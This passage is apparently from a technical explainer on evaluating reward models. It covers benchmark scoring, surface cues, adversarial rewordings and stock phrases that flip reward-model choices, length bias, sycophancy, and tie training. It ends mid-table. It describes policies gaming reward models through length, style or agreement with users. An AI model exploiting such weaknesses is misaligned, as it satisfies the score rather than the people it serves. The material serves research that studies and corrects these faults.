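The Ties part has questions like "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The 25% chance level doesn't apply to this part.

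The top model in the table, with an average of 84.1, is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from Liu and colleagues' work on curated pairs. The best general-purpose language model that Malik and colleagues tried as a judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 79.5, though Google has released several newer models since. Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Some of that drop comes from the format, in which the correct response usually has to outscore three wrong ones instead of one. A model that beats any single wrong response 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

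*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports 87.0 for the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. It reports 83.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, against 75.5 in Malik and colleagues' table. Because the models are the same, the differences must come from how the researchers ran or averaged the test. Averaging over prompts instead of over the six parts would alone raise the top model's score from 84.1 to 88.7. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties part and sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 prompts for developing its method, so its averages cover a different set of prompts. A developer can therefore learn very little from a gap of a few points between scores in different papers.

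### Surface features that give away the answer

A reward model can pass a test for the wrong reason if the right responses look different from the wrong ones. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for such differences. A language model read examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns, such as whether a response exceeds 300 words, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The researchers then tested each pattern against the labels and kept those that also predicted the labels on a separate part of the data.

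In Focus, responses of more than 300 words were wrong 82% of the time, compared with 75% of all responses. Their odds of being wrong were 6.39 times as high as those of shorter responses, which implies that a response of 300 words or fewer was right about 58% of the time. Responses with more than three bullet points or the phrase "In summary," were also more likely to be wrong. A reward model that favoured short, plain text would therefore do well on Focus, while one biased towards longer responses would do badly even if it could tell which answers were on topic.

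In Factuality, by contrast, responses with markdown section headers were right 47% of the time, nearly twice the base rate, so a reward model that favours headers scores higher because of a bias that a benchmark ought to expose. In Maths, half the responses containing "step by step" were right. In Safety, 89% of responses with an apology were right. That link is hardly accidental, since refusing is the right answer there and refusals naturally include apologies. Still, a reward model that favoured refusing everything could score very well in Safety.

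None of the 95 candidate patterns for precise instruction following passed the tests. One likely reason is that Malik and colleagues took all four responses to each of those prompts from the same model. The top reward model also scores lowest on precise instruction following and highest on Safety and Focus, which have strong surface cues. This may be because the model relies on such cues, although precise instruction following may simply be harder to judge.

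Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether any reward model uses these cues. In their experiments with two other text classifiers, the pattern most strongly linked to a label had no reliable effect on either classifier's predictions. To find out whether a reward model uses a cue, a developer has to edit the cue out of some responses and see whether the scores change. For length, an easier check is to calculate accuracy separately for items where the right response is longer and items where it is shorter.

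### Responses from other models

Malik and colleagues drew RewardBench 2's responses from 20 models, partly because reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on. To measure this, they had reward models rank eight models' responses to 977 prompts. Llama-based reward models ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same was true of the Qwen and Tulu families (Tulu is an open model built on Llama). The effect persisted when they separated the reward models by training data. A benchmark with responses from only one family would therefore inflate the scores of reward models built on that family.

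Test results also depend on how the wrong responses were produced. Some of the errors in Factuality were a model's own mistakes, and others were subtle errors that a model was told to insert. Reward models were worse at catching the natural mistakes. A developer who tests only on inserted errors will probably overestimate how well a reward model catches the errors its policy makes.

A high benchmark score may not carry over to a new source of responses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on pairs made from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It used the dataset's best answers as the right responses, and labelled answers from two Llama models as wrong if they were too unlike the reference answers. The reward model scored the right response higher in only 28.4% of pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing.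 Some of the labels may be mistaken, since an answer can differ from the reference and still be true, but random label errors would pull accuracy towards 50%, not below it. The reward model must have been favouring some feature of the "wrong" responses, perhaps a style closer to the model-written text it had trained on.

### The same answer in different words

RM-Bench (2024) tests the effect of style directly. Each right and wrong answer comes in three versions: short, long, and long with markdown formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine pairs. In the three hardest pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that responded only to style would get those three wrong, get the three easiest right and guess on the rest, averaging 50%, the same as chance. The hard pairs are therefore worth reporting separately. The best of Liu and colleagues'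 models averaged 96.0% over all the pairs.

reWordBench (2025) takes RewardBench's pairs and changes them in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos. Guessing still scores 50%, but the result to look at is how far accuracy falls from its level on the original pairs, so there is no single best score to compare. Some reward models with good scores on the originals fell below 50% on altered versions.

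*Preference Instability in Reward Models* searches for changes to the responses that reverse a correct choice. In the paraphrase test, the researchers found the five tokens in each response that most influenced the score and had GPT-4o reword the text there. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping once the reward model's preference changed. In the other test, they added a warning to the better response ("This response may be harmful or misleading") and an endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five such pairs of phrases. The table shows how many initially correct choices they reversed.

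| Reward model | Paraphrase, harmlessness | Paraphrase, TruthfulQA | Added phrases, harmlessness | Added phrases, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 41.0% | 63.1% | 36.0% | 85.0% |
| Skywork, 4 billion parameters | 37.8% | 64.1% | 33.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver, 7 billion parameters | 53.2% | 60.0% | 76.0% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned model, 7 billion parameters | 30.7% | 27.7% | 26.6% | 23.9% |

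These figures measure how often a deliberate search finds a rewording that reverses the reward model's choice, so ordinary rewording would reverse far fewer choices. The results are still relevant to reinforcement learning, because training also searches for whatever raises the policy's score. Some of the edits may have changed more than the wording. In one example, a gentle reply to someone who drinks to feel better became one that starts "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which a human judge might well rate lower.

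The researchers also tried correcting the reward model's scores without changing its weights. They trained the correction on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a small number of active features. For the larger Skywork model on the harmlessness data, the correction restored the right choice in 81.3% of the pairs that added phrases had reversed. With differently worded phrases that weren't used in training, the figure was 68.7%, and for paraphrases it was only 20.5%. The correction for added phrases lowered the model's RewardBench 2 score only slightly, from 87.0 to 86.4. Two reward models can therefore have almost the same benchmark score and differ greatly in how often an added stock phrase reverses their choices.

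### Why accuracy isn't enough

Accuracy ignores the size of the margins, which matters in reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how the spread of the scores affects training. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt, which is also half the average squared margin between two of them:

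$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

If this variance is low, changing how often the policy writes each response hardly changes its average reward. The training objective is then nearly flat, so the policy improves slowly.

Take a policy that writes four responses equally often, and two invented reward models.

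| Response | True quality | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.47 | −0.3 |

Model A correctly orders all six pairs of the four responses, and model B correctly orders only four of the pairs. Both models' scores can run from −1 to 1, but most of A's range separates fluent text from gibberish, which this policy never writes. The variance of the scores over these four responses is 0.0005 for A and 0.325 for B.

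If training can adjust the probability of each response separately, the first small step raises average true quality in proportion to the covariance between true quality and score. That covariance is 0.0075 for A and 0.1425 for B, so quality initially rises 19 times as fast with B, the less accurate model.

With unlimited training and no KL penalty, A would produce the better policy, which would settle on response 1, with a quality of 0.9. B's would settle on response 2, with a quality of 0.6. But with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, the ideal policy under A has an average quality of only 0.52, up from 0.45 at the start, compared with 0.61 under B. Multiplying A's scores by 25 would fix this invented case, but in a real reward model it would also magnify every error of similar size.

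Razin and colleagues prove a general limit. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where the average covers the training prompts and the policy's starting responses. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score.

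Razin and colleagues also prove that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow compared with another that gets almost every pair wrong. The second model may order as few as 2 in every N pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible responses. Any one response appears in that same share of pairs, so the model could correctly rank one excellent response against all the others and get every other pair wrong. The proof assumes that each response has its own adjustable probability, which isn't true of a real language model. They report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some cases, training on a reward model worked better than training on the true reward, because the reward model's scores varied more.

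A reward model can have high variance and still be wrong, scoring bad responses far above good ones. The variance also depends on the policy. Model A would work well for a weak policy that often writes gibberish, but less well as that policy improved. A benchmark that gives each reward model one score for all policies can't show this change.

### From benchmark score to trained policy

Benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-n quite well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's average RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. All the responses came from an early 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. The researchers also tried stronger models, but these got so many of the 16 responses right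 that the choice of reward model didn't make a clear difference. The correlation may therefore be weaker when the policy is already good at the task.

The benchmark was much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with 17 different reward models. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

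| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Trained policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, deliberately bad | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama's chat model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

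Low benchmark scores identified the three deliberately bad reward models. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point difference in score made almost no difference to the policy. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, barely improved the policy. Without the three bad models, the correlation between benchmark score and policy quality is about −0.7, but this mostly reflects the difference between the groups and would change with a different mix of reward models. The same pattern appeared with RM-Bench and the original RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier reported that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies after training.

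The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at picking from the starting policy's responses, so their problem must have come from something that best-of-16 doesn't test. The cause may have been low reward variance, or their ranking may have got worse once the policy began to write different responses, as happens under heavy optimisation. The results don't settle which it was. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, using their own policy's base model and prompts, rather than simply download the model at the top of the table.

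### Checking a reward model against a policy

A developer can use a public benchmark to rule out bad reward models, then test the remaining candidates on the policy itself.

1. Sample 8 to 16 responses from the policy to each of several hundred prompts that it will train on. Have careful judges compare one pair per prompt, and measure how often the reward model agrees with them. With 400 pairs and an accuracy of about 70%, the margin of error is 4 or 5 percentage points.
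2. Calculate the variance of the scores for each prompt. Compare it with the variance under other candidate reward models, after putting all their scores on a common scale.
3. Reword some of the responses, and add or remove headers and bullet points. Compare the change in score with the usual gap between two of the policy's responses.
4. Let the reward model pick the best response to each prompt, and have judges compare its picks with random ones.
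5. Run a short stretch of reinforcement learning. At several points along the way, measure the policy's quality with people, or with tests that don't use the reward model.

The first four checks need no policy training, so they can eliminate most unsuitable candidates with little compute. A reward model isn't ready if it agrees with the judges much less often than they agree with one another, or if a harmless rewording moves a score by as much as the gap between a good response and a bad one. Nearly identical scores for most of the policy's responses are a bad sign unless those responses are equally good. During the short training run, the clearest warning is a reward that keeps rising while independent measures of quality stay flat or fall. If the reward hardly rises, the developer should check the score variance and the KL penalty before starting a longer run.

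## How features that accompany quality come to be rewarded

A spurious feature is a property that correlates with being preferred in the training data but doesn't make a response better. If a reward model scores an answer higher when headers are added and nothing else changes, it is rewarding a spurious feature. Length is the best-known example, and agreement with the user is another. A reward model can learn to reward these features because judges like them. It can also learn to reward them from judges who ignore them, although this requires more than a correlation between the feature and quality.

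### Where the weights settle

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed DPO for a log-linear policy, one whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of a response's features, up to a constant for each prompt. They split the features into causal ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones, which don't. Write Δφ for the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, and θ for how far training has moved the weights from the starting model's. The DPO loss for a pair is then

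$$-\log \sigma(\beta\,\theta \cdot \Delta\phi)$$

A linear reward model, which scores a response as θ·φ, has the loss −log σ(θ·Δφ). This is the same loss with β at 1 and starting weights of zero, so the analysis applies to it and to a linear head on a frozen network. Training usually changes the network's features too, and then the result is only a guide.

For small margins m, a pair's gradient weight of 1 − σ(m) is close to 1/2 − m/4. (The error is below 0.02 for margins up to 1, but reaches 0.12 at a margin of 2.) With this approximation, the average gradient is

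$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\theta, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

Here μ records how much more of each feature the chosen responses have on average. Σ contains the average product of every two feature gaps, including each gap's average square. Training settles where the gradient is zero:

$$\Sigma\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

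With one causal feature c (quality) and one spurious feature s (length), the weight on length comes to

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

The denominator is positive, so the sign depends on the two terms in the numerator. Moya and colleagues call the term with μ_s mean bias, because it is positive when chosen responses are longer on average. They call the other term correlation leakage, because it depends on how closely length gaps follow quality gaps. Despite its name, leakage subtracts from the reward for length when better responses tend to be longer, because it removes the part of the length difference that quality already explains.

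Leakage alone can even produce a penalty. Suppose the chosen response is better by 3 and longer by 1 in half the pairs, and better by 1 and shorter by 1 in the other half. Chosen and rejected responses are then equally long on average, but with β = 1 the weights are 1 for quality and −1 for length.

Moya and colleagues prove that if either μ_s or Σ_cs differs from zero, the weight on spurious features is "generically" not zero.

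### When the two terms cancel

The word "generically" leaves out an important case. Suppose the judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model on quality alone, with true weights θ* that are zero for length. If two responses have a feature gap of d, the judge picks the first with probability σ(θ*·d). The gap between chosen and rejected therefore averages

$$d\,\big(2\sigma(\theta^* \cdot d) - 1\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,d\,(\theta^* \cdot d)$$

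Averaging over all pairs gives μ = Σθ*/2. If β = 1 and the starting weight is zero, the equilibrium condition becomes Σθ = Σθ*, so training recovers the true weights and gives length no weight.

For example, suppose the quality and length gaps each have an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.75, and the true weight on quality is 0.4. The chosen responses are then better by 0.2 and longer by 0.15 on average. A developer who compared the chosen and rejected responses would see that judges tend to choose longer ones. But the mean-bias term is 1 × 0.15 = 0.15 and the leakage term is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so they cancel.

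The cancellation also holds when margins are large. Scores based on quality alone match every win rate here, so Pukdee and colleagues' projection result implies that training on enough data will recover them.

Moya and colleagues name exact cancellation as an exception in their proof. In a footnote, they set such cases aside as having measure zero, which means that randomly chosen values of μ and Σ would almost never produce one. But the judges' choices link μ to Σ, and when those choices follow the Bradley-Terry model on quality alone, the exception always occurs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a correlation between length and quality is enough to make a reward model favour length.

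Their own simulations give mixed evidence for cancellation. In one, the labels depend only on the causal features, and the spurious weights overshoot early in training and then drift down, as expected under cancellation. In another, the listed label rule also uses only causal features, but accuracy falls just below chance when the researchers reverse the spurious features, even with 50,000 training pairs. Exact cancellation would leave accuracy almost unchanged, so this result is hard to reconcile with it. A limit on the size of the weights would leave some reward on the spurious features, but probably not enough to push accuracy below chance.

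Cancellation is also fragile because it holds only at the end of training, and developers usually go through the pairs only once. The first step moves the weights in proportion to μ, so in the example length starts with 75% as much weight as quality. Under the same approximation, the length weight rises to 31% of the true quality weight before it falls, and it is still 10% of the true quality weight when the quality weight has reached 90% of its true value.

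A more serious problem is that a reward model measures quality imperfectly. If its features miss some of what the judges saw, length carries extra information about what they preferred. When length and the model's estimate of quality have independent errors of the same size, the best prediction gives them equal weight. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) simulated data of this kind in *Selective Tie Learning*. The simulated judges responded only to a hidden quality, which the core features recorded with noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 pairs was right 86.0% of the time on new pairs like those in training. Accuracy fell to 71.0% when the spurious features no longer carried any information.

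### A judge who never makes a mistake

The terms can also fail to cancel when the judge is too reliable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse response should sometimes win when the two are close in quality, but in this example the better response always wins.

| Share of pairs | Quality gap | Length gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 3 | 1 |
| 20% | 2 | −1 |

The chosen responses are better by 2 and longer by 0.6 on average. The average squares are 4.8 for quality and 1 for length, and the average product is 1.2. With β at 1, the weight on length is

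$$\theta_s = 2 \cdot \frac{4.8 \times 0.6 - 1.2 \times 2}{4.8 \times 1 - 1.2^2} = 2 \cdot \frac{2.88 - 2.40}{3.36} \approx 0.29$$

and the weight on quality is 0.76. Now take a new pair in which one response is better by 0.3 but shorter by 1. Its margin is 0.3 × 0.76 − 0.29, or about −0.06, so the reward model prefers the worse response.

These weights give the training pairs margins of between 1.0 and 2.6, which are too large for the approximation to be reliable. Under the exact loss, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, because some weights order every pair correctly. Their direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest training margin as large as possible for weights of a given overall size. Here that direction is 2 parts quality to 1 part length. The new pair then has a margin of 0.6 − 1, or −0.4, so the reward model still gets it wrong,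 by more than before.

A reward model that used only quality would also have ordered every training pair correctly, but with weights of the same overall size, its narrowest margin would have been 2.2 instead of 3. Length widens the margin in the pairs where the quality gap is smallest, so the loss favours using length even though the judge never did.

### More pairs from the same source

A million more pairs in the same proportions wouldn't change μ, Σ or the maximum-margin direction, so the reward model would keep its bonus for length. Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this. They divide the trained policy's shortfall in use into an estimation error, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows, and a shift term, which doesn't. If the causal features keep the same averages in use as in training, the change in the objective is roughly

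$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\theta_s \cdot \big(\mu_s^{\text{use}} - \mu_s^{\text{training}}\big)$$

A weight on length therefore does no harm on average as long as length correlates with quality as it did in training. It does harm when that relationship changes. Reinforcement learning can itself cause this change, because rewarding length trains the policy to produce longer responses whether or not they are better.

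In a test with small neural networks, a random nonlinear mixture hid the causal and spurious features. The networks were right on only about 25% of pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed, and adding training pairs didn't raise their accuracy.

More data removes a learned weight on length only if the judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model on quality and the reward model can measure quality accurately. In that case, the weight is just estimation error. Otherwise, the developer needs different pairs. In the worked example, pairs in which the better response is only 0.3 higher in quality and is shorter by 1 would contradict the learned weights.

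### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, can arise in the same way, because users are often right and so agreeing with them tends to accompany quality. *Selective Tie Learning* cites *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), as evidence that sycophancy persists in models trained with human feedback.

Suppose each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer agrees with the user's stated view in 80% of pairs, and the incorrect answer does in 20%. The judge always picks the correct answer. If the reward model can recognise correct answers, it learns no bonus for agreement. The correctness gap is 1 in every pair, so the agreement gap and the product of the two gaps both average 0.6, and the two terms in the formula cancel.

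Now suppose the reward model can detect which answer is correct in only half of the pairs. In the other half, agreement is the only feature it can use, and the agreeing answer is preferred 4 to 1. The exact loss is lowest when agreement is worth ln 4, or 1.39 points. The weight on correctness can grow without limit, so with enough training the agreement bonus causes no errors on questions where the model can detect correctness. On other questions, the model scores the agreeing answer higher even when the user is wrong.

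Rewarding agreement with the user is reasonable on the training pairs, but it becomes a mistake when users are wrong more often or when the policy learns to agree with everyone. Changing the mix of pairs would help. If the user were wrong in half of the pairs that the reward model can't check, agreement would not predict which response is preferred in those pairs, and the bonus for it would disappear.

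Sycophancy has other possible causes. Judges may like answers that agree with them, in which case the labels favour agreement. Blank and colleagues' delta-learning pairs didn't favour agreement, but they still made DPO students more sycophantic because of the models that wrote the responses.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features and picks the winner of each pair at random. This leaves the loss function unchanged and has the same average effect as counting a tie as half a win for each response. Unlike half-win counting, tie training has the developer deliberately create or look for ties.

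Random labels have an effect because the pairwise loss gives more weight to pairs that the model gets wrong. If the reward model scores the longer of two equally good responses 2 points higher, the gradient weight is 0.12 when the coin flip picks the longer one and 0.88 when it picks the shorter one. On average, the updates shrink the gap until it reaches zero. Because the two responses are equal in quality, the pair doesn't directly change the weight the model gives to quality.

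In the small-margin analysis, ties add nothing to μ, because the random labels average out. They add to Σ, but only in the entries for spurious features. If a share α of the training pairs are ordinary ones, the weights settle where

$$\big(\alpha\,\Sigma + (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\big)\,\theta = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\mu$$

In the worked example, suppose the developer adds ties with a length gap of 1 until they make up 30% of the data. The weight on length falls from 0.29 to 0.18, and the weight on quality rises slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79. The new pair's margin becomes 0.06, so the reward model scores the better response higher. With the exact loss and enough training, the length weight eventually falls to zero, because the weight on quality can keep growing while any weight on length raises the loss on the ties.

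Ties help more when their spurious differences are large. If those differences have an average square of σ² in ties and λ₀ in ordinary pairs, and are equally spread over all spurious features, the spurious weights shrink to at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of their former size. With σ² five times λ₀, making 10% of the data ties cuts the weights to 64%, and 30% cuts them to 32%. The proof needs a technical condition that rules out ties which strengthen the spurious signal through its link with the causal features. The formula matched simulations of linear models.

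In the neural-network test, using ties for a quarter of the data raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from about 25% to about 70% without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs. The benefit was hard to see with small training sets, where estimation error was the larger problem.

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined a hotel's true value, while building age, lobby size and other irrelevant details correlated with that value in training. Tie training left accuracy on pairs like those in training at about 92%. It raised accuracy from 74.0% to 82.9% when the irrelevant details no longer correlated with value, and from 64.2% to 86.7% when the correlation was reversed. If the test sets were otherwise alike, a model that ignored those details would have scored about the same on all three, so these results don't show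 that the model had stopped using them.

### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore describes a way to pick the most useful ones:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs.
2. Copy some of the chosen responses and change only their spurious features, for example by removing emojis.
3. Score the original and the copy, and keep the ties with the largest score gaps in either direction.
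4. Train a new model from the same starting point on the ordinary pairs and these ties, with a coin flip to pick the winner of each tie.

The method follows from a calculation of how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. The paper measures this reliance by the average square of their contribution to the margin. When a tie enters training with a small weight, the predicted reduction is proportional to

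$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right) a_j$$

where m_j is the score gap and a_j is the alignment, a measure of whether the tie pushes the spurious weights in a helpful direction after the other weights have readjusted. If the two factors have opposite signs, the tie makes the problem worse. In linear models this calculation was very accurate. It had a relative error of 4.2% and correctly predicted whether a tie would help or harm 99.8% of the time.

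Computing the alignment for a language model takes a lot of computation because it requires the curvature of the loss and a gradient for every tie. Computing the score gap, m, requires only running the model on both responses. If the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in ordinary pairs, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m·tanh(m/2). A tie with a score gap of 2 should then help about 76 times as much as one with a gap of 0.2.

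Two experiments used DPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each with 5,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 candidate ties. One was a version of the hotel task. In the other, the safe response always won, and the researchers inserted blue diamond emojis so that the safe response nearly always had more than the unsafe one. The table shows accuracy when the spurious features carry no information about the winner, along with results for the simulated linear model.

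| Ties added | Linear model | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| 100 (linear) or 500, at random | 77.1% | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| Same number, largest score gaps | 80.2% | 92.9% | 81.3% |
| All 500 (linear) or 2,000 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 84.0% |

Selecting a fifth or a quarter of the ties by score gap gave most of the benefit of using them all. When the researchers reversed the correlations, accuracy on hotels was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. On emojis it was 68.4% and 59.3%. A small neural reward model did better with 500 selected ties than with 1,500 random ones. The full calculation gave similar results to the score gap in most tests and worse ones on emojis, so it hardly seems worth the extra computation. Selection also did better with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but that was a single run and so is weak evidence.

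Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy on data where the shortcut works. Training on all the emoji ties reduced accuracy on pairs like those in training from 96.1% to 92.6%. A developer who judges tie training only on held-out pairs like these would see only the drop in accuracy.

Retraining from the original starting point also mattered. When the researchers instead continued from the already trained hotel model with all 2,000 ties, accuracy without the shortcut rose to 86.9%, but the average squared score gap on separate test ties also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. Retraining from the original starting point reduced that gap to 0.5. Developers should therefore measure the score gap on ties directly, since accuracy can improve while the model still reacts strongly to a feature that should make no difference.

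### Are the ties really equal?

The experiments used features that software could change without affecting quality, such as a blue diamond, which can be deleted without changing the advice. Length is harder to isolate, because deleting a paragraph may remove something useful and padding may make the response worse. Agreement is harder still, because an answer that endorses a false belief is worse than one that corrects it, so the two can't form a tie. A developer could make ties from matters of taste or harmless compliments, but the most important case, false beliefs, requires ordinary pairs in which the correction is preferred.

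Tied responses don't have to be exactly equal in quality. The neural-network and hotel experiments by Moya and colleagues used near-ties, whose small quality gaps matter little if the spurious differences are much larger. The developer doesn't always have to identify the spurious feature either, since a varied collection of equally good responses will differ in many features. RRM, a 2025 method for training reward models, treats two responses written for other prompts as tied, because neither answers the current one. According to *Selective Tie Learning*, its theory doesn't cover such pairs, because the responses also differ in their core content. Neither paper tested tie training on natural preference data, where nobody knows in advance which features are spurious.

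If people decide which responses are equal, their biases affect the ties. Suppose a judge unknowingly treats one unit of length as worth half a unit of quality. When this judge calls two responses equal and one is longer by 1, the longer one is actually worse by 0.5. Labelling these ties at random pushes the margin θ_s − 0.5θ_c towards zero, where θ_s and θ_c are the reward model's weights on length and quality. The model therefore learns to weight length half as much as quality, as the judge does. Adding more of these ties makes the model match the bias more closely.

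Tie training can still help if the people who certify the ties are more careful than those who labelled the ordinary pairs. If the certifiers treat a unit of length as worth only 0.1 units of quality, the ties pull the reward model's weight on length towards 0.1. A few hundred ties may be enough to make a difference, so a developer could afford the kind of careful checking that improved the labels in Liu and colleagues' tests.

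## Measuring and correcting length bias

A reward model can look accurate while doing little more than picking the longer response. Suppose the preferred response is the longer one in 70% of test pairs, and the reward model is right on 85% of those pairs and 45% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 73%, barely above the 70% it would get by always choosing the longer response. Measuring accuracy separately on the two groups reveals that the model does worse than chance when the preferred response is shorter.

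The split also gives a rough estimate of how much length contributes. The log-odds of a correct choice can be modelled as a quality term plus a length term in the first group, and as the quality term minus the length term in the second. The log-odds in the two groups are 1.73 and −0.20, so the quality term is 0.77 and the length term is 0.97. Without the length term, the model would be right about 68% of the time in both groups. Removing the bias would lower its accuracy on this test by five points, so a developer who compared only the overall figures would keep the biased model.

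That estimate assumes that the two groups are equally hard, but pairs with a shorter winner may be harder to judge. A second check is to score several responses to the same prompt and correlate score with length. Mixing prompts can hide the bias. Suppose two responses to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and score 2 and 3, while two responses to another prompt have 300 and 400 words and score 1.5 and 2.5. The correlation over all four responses is zero, yet the longer response to each prompt scores a point more. The correlation within each prompt is the relevant one because best-of-n and reinforcement learning both respond to score differences between responses to the same prompt. The most direct check is to edit a response to change its length and little else.

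### How much of the training gain was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of length bias in RLHF. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models as reward models on three public datasets, then used the reward models' scores to train policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
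| Task | Long answers to general questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
| Source of the preferences | Human judges | Upvotes | A model prompted to write better and worse replies |
| Pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
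| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The labels favoured longer responses only mildly, but the reward models' scores followed length closely. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group. Any gain that remained could not be due to longer answers. On WebGPT, only 2.0% of the gain remained. That figure is uncertain because few WebGPT responses from before and after training fell into the same group, but a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, still gave only 15.1%. The share was higher on Stack, which may be partly because its answers were already close to the limit on response length before PPO.

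They then replaced the reward model with a formula that doesn't read the answer at all:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where L is a target length. With L at 156 tokens, as on WebGPT, a 100-token answer earns 0.64 and a 156-token answer earns the maximum of 1. Simulated judges, which were language models, compared each trained policy's answers with those of the starting model.

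| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The simulated judges may like long answers too, but the last row suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest sample gave longer answers than training on length did, but those answers won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by becoming more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the win rates on those two datasets fell to 53% and 51%. So training on length improved the answers somewhat, and training on tens of thousands of comparisons added almost nothing beyond that.

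### What balancing the data did

Singhal and colleagues next balanced the training pairs by length. When pairs whose preferred response was 20 tokens longer outnumbered pairs whose preferred response was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded the excess. In another test, they kept all the pairs and added random ones. Each added pair matched a prompt's rejected response against a response to a different prompt, and they marked the on-topic response as preferred. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, followed by its correlation with length.

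| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
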